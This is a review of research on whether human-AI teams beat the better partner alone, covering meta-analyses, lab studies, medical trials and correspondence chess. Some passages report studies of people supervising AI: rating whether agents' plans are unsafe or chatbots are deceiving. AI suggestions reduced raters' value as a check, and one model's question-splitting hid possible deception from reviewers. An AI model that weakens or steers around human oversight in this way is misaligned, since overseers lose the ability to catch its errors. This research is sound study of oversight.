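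Comparing a team with the better of its two partners is slightly biased against the team. Average scores include some luck, so if the person, the AI and the team are all equally good, the higher of the two partners' scores is usually too high. If each average has the sampling error of a group of 50 people, the higher one will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high, and the team would get a g of −0.08. With groups of 20, the bias is about 0.13. It fades when one partner is clearly better, because the same partner then scores higher nearly every time. The bias may therefore account for part of the −0.23, but for little of the −0.54.

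The comparison also relies on hindsight, because an organisation may not have known how to pick the better partner before the results came in.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, raise a different objection. They checked whether the same 74 studies let participants learn how good the AI was. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 studies had conditions that showed participants the correct answer after each case. Teams in those conditions scored +0.12 against the better partner and teams without such feedback scored −0.17, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

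The link between feedback and team performance was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. When the AI gave explanations, g was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. That makes sense, since an explanation helps people only if they can find out whether explanations like it tend to be sound. But the +0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, its confidence interval includes zero, and no study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

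Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with published case-by-case data. Participants learned to go along with the better-performing AI when informative signals were available. But someone who has learned only to agree adds nothing to the AI's answer. Many workplaces also lack feedback. The Leeds insurance office, for example, gets none on its rejected claims if it never reopens them.

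### The same comparison with generative AI

The improvement after 2021 has not continued with language models, according to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*. They rebuilt their meta-analysis for generative AI alone, this time with AI agents doing nearly all the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked samples. Claude found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, although the human checks were small and the researchers did them themselves.

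By late October 2026 the collection held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, including some medical studies. It had almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of −0.35, which is somewhat worse than in 2024. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the second effect shrinks to −0.20, still significantly below zero.

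The −0.35 comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. The rest of the collection, more than 90% of it, has no score for the AI working alone. Almost all measurements of work with generative AI therefore concern augmentation and can't show whether the person was a bottleneck. The collection also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models tested tend to be well behind the newest ones.

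Two large experiments from 2026 show in more detail where human-AI teams fall short. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to 416 online raters and to AI models. The questions resembled the work of supervising AI, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was deceiving someone. Three raters voted on each question, and their joint answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

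The raters and Sonnet had similar scores but often got different questions right. The raters were right on 12.7% of all questions where Sonnet was wrong, and wrong on 15.5% where Sonnet was right. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to capture some of this 12.7-point gain over Sonnet alone with rules that chose the human or the AI answer by confidence. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and partner. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone.

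Shi and colleagues also tried helping the raters. In one version, they showed the raters Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. A second method, using Google's Gemini, produced much the same pattern. The raters' answers became more like the AI's, which made the raters less useful as a check on it. The researchers caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect.

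Raters also rarely found the right answer among Sonnet's suggestions when its first choice was wrong. On questions about whether an AI was lying, raters who picked from its list of three chose the correct answer only 11% of the time when it was one of the other two suggestions.

One of their results favours keeping people involved. The raters' errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). Steyvers and colleagues estimated similar figures for pictures in 2022. A perfect referee choosing between a model and the raters would also score higher, at about 78 or 79%, than one choosing between the two models, at 75%. People still tend to make different mistakes from models, though nobody in these experiments could use that difference to get better answers.

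Combining human and AI answers has less to offer when the AI is further ahead. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, ran a similar test with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,586 questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. On the questions they held back for testing, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of the human participants scored 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3% by using the AI's answer nearly every time. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from zero.

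Both teams chose questions that the AI often got wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted only question sets on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run, and Xu and colleagues dropped a set of factual questions from these tests because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. People in their studies got 81.7% of those questions right. This selection is reasonable when looking for synergy, but it means the results overstate what people could add across everything the AI does. On the other hand, the participants were ordinary online workers, and specialists might have caught more of the AI's mistakes on the harder science questions.

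People can also reduce accuracy before they evaluate the AI's answer, by giving it an unclear question. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered test questions either alone or with a chatbot. For some combinations of model and subject, people with the chatbot did better than people alone but worse than the chatbot alone. Part of this shortfall arose because the chatbot tested alone received the full question and all the answer options, while users described the problem more ambiguously. Users also caught some errors in the chatbot's reasoning, and there were more to catch with a weaker model.

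Teams can easily outperform either partner alone on tasks designed for the purpose. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gave 45 experienced developers programming tasks with unclear requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. The AI models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the developers alone 18.89%, and the developers with AI 31.11%. But the test included a type of task only if a standard model passed it at most 5% of the time and stronger models at most 10%. The researchers also added tedious parts that make working by hand slow. The selection rule ensured that the person would be the stronger partner, and the 2024 results also lead us to expect a gain in that case. The study doesn't show how often real programming work looks like this, and that changes with each new model.

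### Dividing the work, or letting the AI decide

If people choose badly between their own answer and the AI's, the AI can decide who answers instead. In one of the three experiments in the 2024 sample that divided the work between people and AI, Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI to label images and to predict how a person would label them. The AI kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than the person and gave the person the rest. The team got 84% right, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

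In another of the three experiments, Lai and colleagues had an AI draft summaries of posts for people to edit. The edited drafts scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch and 4.7 for the AI alone. Pooling these two experiments with the third, which was about physiotherapy, gives a g of +0.22 with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the teams did better or worse than the better partner alone. In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call this result exploratory because such experiments may differ from the others in many other ways.

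More recent attempts show how hard it is to divide a task well. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break the questions it was least certain about into smaller ones, about nine for each, and send people the parts it was unsure of. This improved performance on questions about long texts and facts, seriously hurt it on graduate-level science questions, and made no difference in detecting deception. When an AI might have been deceiving someone in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, so nobody got to consider whether the AI was being deceptive.

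Shi and colleagues found a different problem with Gemini. On one set of questions, about cultural knowledge, the model answered 96% of the smaller questions in advance and left none for the person in 86.5% of sessions, so in practice people were reviewing the AI's answers again.

Hemmer's AI had learned from examples how people label images like the ones it was sorting, an advantage the later systems lacked. Xu and colleagues relied mainly on the model's own confidence, which on deception questions was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Peng and colleagues' theorem likewise points to a lack of data on how the two partners behave together.

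The clearest test of who should decide is a classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In it, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much adds storage costs. A standard formula suggested an order in each period, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could see the suggestion and change it. Each participant played the game with three products, one under each of the three arrangements that involved a person. A higher score means more profit.

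| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| AI, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| AI, with written guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the AI's suggestion and reasoning | 0.534 |

Giving people the final say raised the score by about 10% over the AI alone, even though people alone did slightly worse than the AI, which under the 2024 pattern should have led to a loss. When the AI decided and the person advised, the score was no higher than the AI's own, and possibly a little lower. Giving the AI the final say is therefore not enough to avoid a loss, at least when the person can only send general advice every few periods. Baek and colleagues think that more frequent and better-structured guidance might close the gap.

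Participants helped in specific ways. For one product, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The AI sometimes missed this too and ordered too little, and participants noticed and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and cut their orders for a blazer in summer. Players also saw the actual demand after every order, feedback that most of the 2024 experiments lacked. Berger and colleagues would expect that to help, although nobody has tested whether it explains the result.

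A higher average for teams doesn't prove that any one team beat its better partner. Suppose the AI scores 0.50 alone, one player scores 0.40 alone and another scores 0.60. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.50 and 0.60. Their average of 0.55 is higher than both the AI's score and the players' solo average of 0.50, but neither player scored higher than both the AI and their own solo score. Choosing well like this would still be useful to the shop, but neither team would have produced anything that one partner couldn't produce alone.

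Baek and colleagues checked for this by comparing whole groups. If 70% of people could not pass a certain score either alone or by copying the AI, but only 10% of those working with the AI failed to pass it, then at least 60% must have done better working with the AI than they would have alone or by copying it. For the three products, the minimum shares were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%.

The two lower figures are weaker evidence of synergy than they appear. The method searches for the largest gap between two groups, and with about 23 people in each, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points. For the product with the 30.2% figure, the average gain over the better option was slightly negative, at −0.012. The evidence for real synergy therefore comes mostly from one of the three products, played against a fast, inexpensive model. A stronger model that wrote off lost shipments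 by itself would leave the players with less to correct.

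## Trials with doctors: diagnosis and medical imaging

The participants in most laboratory experiments had no special training in the task, and specialists might know better when to overrule an AI. Medicine is the best place to check this because hundreds of practising doctors have worked through the same cases with and without AI, and researchers in several trials also scored the AI alone.

### Radiologists who see the AI's estimate

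Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first released in 2023 and revised since), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an image-recognition network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability that a patient has each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two of them, a cloudy area in the lung and an abnormality in or around the heart.

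Each radiologist worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Comparing separate groups would have required far more radiologists, because they differ so much in skill. The AI never had the clinical history.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists from another hospital judged every patient, and a condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with this panel. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern with several other definitions.

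By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of one radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but on average the radiologists became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Access to the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

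The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability near zero that the condition was present, and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI's estimate also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been correctly confident that the condition was absent less accurate.

### How they measured the two mistakes

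To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues needed each radiologist's assessments of the same patients with and without the AI. They had these for 68 of the 227 radiologists. Of these, 33 assessed the same 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier assessments. The other 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The next step was to work out how far the AI's number *should* have moved each radiologist. A statistical model learned how often a condition was present for each combination of a radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. The researchers then fitted a formula to what the radiologists actually reported, in the same log-odds that serve as weights for votes:

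final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. Someone with b smaller than d gives the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion.

"Evidence from the AI" can mean two things. A perfect reasoner would count only what the AI's number adds to what they have already seen on the X-ray. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own would count what the number would mean to somebody with no other information. Agarwal and colleagues tested which meaning made the formula fit the radiologists' actual answers better. The version that assumed independence fit much better, with a misfit score of 3 compared with about 30 for the versions that allowed for the overlap. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence roughly a quarter of its full weight and treated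 it as independent of their own, which is the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model.

A hypothetical case shows how these errors work. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, estimates a 50% chance of disease, and then learns that the AI's estimate is 30%. On its own, 30% would be weak evidence of disease, because it is above the 20% base rate. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence therefore raises their own, to 63% if they give the AI's full weight and to 53% if they give it a weight of 0.26. But the AI looked at the same shadow. Among the patients whom this radiologist puts at 50%, the AI might typically give 60% for those who are ill and 30% for those who are healthy, in which case its estimate of 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs.

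The real radiologists made this mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their estimates were higher on average when they saw it than when they didn't, whereas a perfect reasoner's would have been lower.

Of the two mistakes, only ignoring the overlap can make a person less accurate, because it may move their estimate in the wrong direction. Someone who merely gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap could move radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of the readings, and in those the AI's estimate did make them less accurate.

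Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of lawsuits could explain the results. A radiologist afraid to rule anything out might report either their own probability or the AI's, whichever was higher. But the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, which they would not have done under that rule.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Martin in which people who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' idea that successful teams depend on people knowing when to trust themselves.

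### The AI or the doctor, but rarely both

If advice does so little for the radiologists, a hospital might do better to decide who reads each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's probability for each patient to calculate whether the best choice was the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and tried a wide range of dollar costs for a missed diagnosis.

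For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. The cases that go to radiologists are those where the AI's probability is in the middle, and seeing the estimate in those cases made radiologists perform worse. Where seeing it helped them, the AI alone still did better, so there was no reason to involve a radiologist. The split with the fewest errors would also have saved $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

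The conclusion depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they made none, the same calculation would send many more patients to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated this split from existing readings and did not test it in a clinic. They acknowledge that radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might read them differently. The calculation also deals with one condition at a time, while a real report covers everything on the X-ray. CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only the image. A newer system that also used the clinical history would have some of the information that made the radiologists worth consulting.

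### GPT-4 alone against doctors who could use it

Language models can take in the history, examination findings and test results together, so researchers can test them on whole diagnoses. The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work on up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and were unpublished, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources.

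For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who wrote them. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers entered the cases using instructions they had refined beforehand.

GPT-4's 92% is its score on the grading rubric, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points. Most of the others were for a full account of the evidence for and against three diagnoses, which a language model writes in seconds and a doctor with about nine minutes per case may cut short. The AI's score also came from only 18 answers, three for each case, and its lead of 16 percentage points over the doctors without GPT-4 could plausibly have been from 2 to 30.

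Still, doctors who could use GPT-4 did not do as well as GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors, who had no training in using it, may have asked it poor questions. Others have suggested that doctors stick to their first idea or dismiss correct suggestions that contradict it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial measured none of these possible causes.

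### Training, better design and newer models

Later researchers tested some of these explanations. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, kept the scoring method but changed how doctors worked with the AI. Their version of GPT-4 produced its own assessment of the case, compared it with the doctor's and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Among the 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's assessment and revising their answers.

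Of these trials, Everett and colleagues' came closest to closing the gap. They report the AI's own score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results, and it was not significantly higher than the doctors'. They had only 30 AI answers, though, so the AI could have been several points better without the trial detecting it. They also saw signs that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer when it had one, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first.

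*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in Pakistan, reports a trial of GPT-4o. The 58 doctors who completed it had first received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. Doctors with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for doctors with only conventional resources, but GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Both groups had the training, so the trial shows how access to the AI affected trained doctors' scores but can't show how much the training contributed.

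The largest gap in these trials appeared with the newest model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. One group worked alone. The other answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could change its answers.

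| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first three rows show points for reasoning and the last shows correct diagnoses, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The AI alone has the highest score in every row, as the 2024 meta-analysis would lead us to expect when the AI is the stronger partner.

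Bentegeac and colleagues also found that kidney doctors often rejected correct advice. In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinician switched to the right answer in 85 of these and kept a wrong one in 93. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. These clinicians lost accuracy by turning down good advice, much as the radiologists did by giving the AI too little weight. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists corrected a similar share of their wrong diagnoses, between 35% and 47%, after seeing an AI's advice, though they sometimes accepted wrong suggestions.

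Clinicians would have scored about 77% if they had copied GPT-5 every time. But they couldn't have known that in advance, and a specialist who has just reached a different diagnosis has a reason to doubt GPT-5's. Bentegeac and colleagues think better interfaces and training would help. Everett and colleagues' result gives some support to the idea that better interfaces help, but no trial here compared training with no training.

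### What a written case leaves out

In all four of these trials, "AI alone" means an AI that works from a doctor's notes. Before the AI saw the case, someone had already talked to the patient, decided what to ask next, examined them, ordered the tests and written down the parts that mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify AI diagnosis without a doctor, because the cases did not test interviewing the patient or collecting the data. They did replace technical terms that would give the diagnosis away with plain descriptions such as "purple, red, lacy rash", but a doctor still had to notice the rash.

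Written cases also remove the doctor's best chance of contributing, which is knowing things about the patient that the AI can't find out. In a real consultation the doctor sees how the patient walks in, and may know that they stopped taking their tablets last year. According to LUMS, the Pakistani doctors beat GPT-4o in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and the patient's circumstances. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat the human comparison group in only a third of head-to-head tests. The models won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

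Two trials have tested language models in clinics where staff saw patients in person. The larger, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult, treated the patients. For half of the officers, an AI checked the medical record as they filled it in and showed a red alert if it detected a serious problem.

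Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the AI, but chance could explain this. Experts rated the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans as better when they had the AI. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response justified only 28.4% of the time.

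Judging by the records, then, the Kenyan officers also seem to have set aside a lot of good advice. But the panel never met the patients, and the officers may have known something that was not in the record. Treatment also failed so rarely that following every alert might not have changed the result much.

The second trial had a better way of finding out who was right. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers in two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient, get feedback from a language model and revise the plan if they wished. A doctor then saw the same patient in person and judged the plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common illnesses. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. On average, though, their diagnoses did not match the doctor's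 significantly more often, and they did not detect significantly more of the illnesses tested for. They followed advice the doctor agreed with only slightly more often than advice the doctor disagreed with.

These workers took the AI's advice seriously but couldn't tell which advice to follow. Academic doctors who later reviewed a selection of the written notes did see some improvement in the care of long-term risks. So the AI's help looked better to doctors who had only the notes than to the doctor who had examined the patient, which is a reason to be cautious about scores from written cases. Neither clinic trial tested the AI alone, so neither can show whether it would have done better without the staff's judgement.

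### Mammograms: the AI sorts and people read

The MASAI trial tested a different arrangement on real patients in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers as they read.

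The cancers that screening misses are hard to measure, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

| Outcome | AI sorts, one or two radiologists read | Two radiologists read everything |
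|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the AI found a significantly larger share of cancers without more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the AI, but that difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out only to show that the new procedure would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly passed that test.

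Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI procedure found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is close to the 45% reduction expected if one radiologist reads 90 of every 100 mammograms and two read the other 10, which takes 110 readings instead of 200.

The final figures behind the 29% increase in detection imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. But there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would not have shown up within two years. Many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. But some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman,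 and the trial can't yet show how many.

### Why dividing the work went better

The Swedish radiologists used the AI's score very differently from those in Agarwal and colleagues' study. A fixed rule determined from the risk score how many people would read the scan, so nobody had to judge how much a score of 7 should change their opinion. Errors in the score also had fairly minor consequences. A score that was too high led to one unnecessary reading, and a radiologist still read the scan if the score was too low.

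Dividing the work also saved time, while giving doctors AI advice mostly did not. The chest radiologists took slightly longer with the AI, and the doctors in Goh's, Qazi's and Bentegeac's trials were not significantly faster with it. In another trial, on how to manage patients after diagnosis, GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Having to consider the AI's answer as well as the case adds to a doctor's work.

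MASAI, however, compared the new procedure with reading by two radiologists and had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. The work was also not fully divided between the AI and the radiologists, because the radiologists had the AI's support while they read and could have given it too much or too little weight.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result, and any scan that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had picked it out, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Across 58,344 women, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The AI replaced the second radiologist for every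 woman, and the first radiologist couldn't double-count its evidence because they hadn't seen it.

Results outside Sweden were similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and the reading work fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gain. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the size of the benefit also depends on the AI product and on how a clinic uses it in its screening procedure.

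Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for chest X-rays goes further than any of these programmes by letting the AI decide the clear cases without a human reader. In MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram, and single readings of the roughly 90% with scores of 1 to 9 now make up most of the remaining work. Only a trial in which nobody reads the lowest-scoring mammograms could show whether the radiologist catches cancers there that the AI misses, or just spends time better used on doubtful scans.

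## Records of play: chess and Go after AI passed the best players

Chess players have had AI that rivals experts since the late 1990s, whereas hospitals have had it for only a few years. Chess therefore has the longest record of what happens to human partners once AI outperforms them.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, as Friedel (2026), who was on Kasparov's team, recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Chess programs, called engines, have since become much stronger than any unaided person. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has a rating of about 3653, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. That is nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history. By the formula behind chess ratings, someone 800 points behind should take about 1% of the points, though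 this figure is rough because engines and people rarely play each other. It is still an open question whether a person can improve an engine's play.

### Kasparov and the freestyle tournament

In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines caught both players' tactical slips, which removed his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to prove this, and no engine played alone for comparison.

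A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters (holders of the highest chess title) entered with strong machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov wrote that they were very good at making their engines look deeply into the right positions, and that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

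Kasparov concluded that the process mattered most. A weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their machines less well. This was synergy, at least in 2005. The amateurs knew when to question the machine and when to leave it alone, a skill most participants in the laboratory experiments lacked. But one tournament can't show whether that skill keeps its value as engines improve by hundreds of rating points.

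### Two decades of correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, opponents play from home and have about five days on average for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and a ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Its Rules Committee has discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

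Each player in the world championship final plays every other finalist once. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the wins and draws in each final up to the 32nd, and the federation's report covers the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
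| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

Only one of the 136 games in the 32nd final was won by outplaying an opponent, although its 17 decisive games look like a small recovery. A correspondence player with a senior master's title went through those 17 games in a blog post, *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023). Thirteen were losses by a single player who had withdrawn, one was a resignation in a level position, and two were decided by one-move blunders.

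The champion, Jon Edwards, says in his 2023 article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his two wins came from his opponent's clerical error in entering a move. The other was against the player who withdrew. Four players tied on 9 points out of 16, and the tie-break rewarded wins against higher-placed opponents. All four had beaten the player who withdrew and one other opponent. The opponent who made the error finished half a point above the other opponent each of Edwards's three rivals had beaten, so that win gave Edwards the world title by 68.25 to 68.

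Every game that two players finished in the 33rd final was a draw. The federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten resulting from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion. He had drawn six games and forfeited the ten still in progress, according to a Chessgames profile, *Aleksandr Dronov*. The ten opponents who won by forfeit became joint world champions, and the six who had already drawn with him missed the title by half a point. People often describe the final as all draws. One commenter in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, gives it as "126 draws and zero decisive games", which omits the ten forfeits.

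Over the two finals, then, 272 games produced 27 wins, and on the blog's reckoning good play accounts for one of them.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the federation couldn't find 17 who were both qualified and willing. By late August 2026, about 57 of its 105 games (54%) had finished, all drawn, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). Despite the decline at the top, entries for the preliminary round rose by 23% in 2026, to 221.

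### What the champion says he contributed

Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, rejects the idea that the best computer simply won, and insists that the best players do not let the machine choose their moves. He owns two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he accepts that nobody can compete without such equipment. As evidence, he says that Russian players could not get powerful computers under sanctions and finished near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad. However, three Russians shared the 33rd world title, so if sanctions did limit their hardware, it was still good enough to draw.

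Edwards describes choosing the opening as one of his contributions. As Black, he gave up a favourite defence because it risked a loss against computer-assisted opponents. As White, he looked for positions with a locked pawn structure, where the players can manoeuvre for a long time. Lines with many forced exchanges give the opponent's engine a clear path to a draw. He says that several opponents in the final made this mistake against him, and that his computer found the draw easily in those games.

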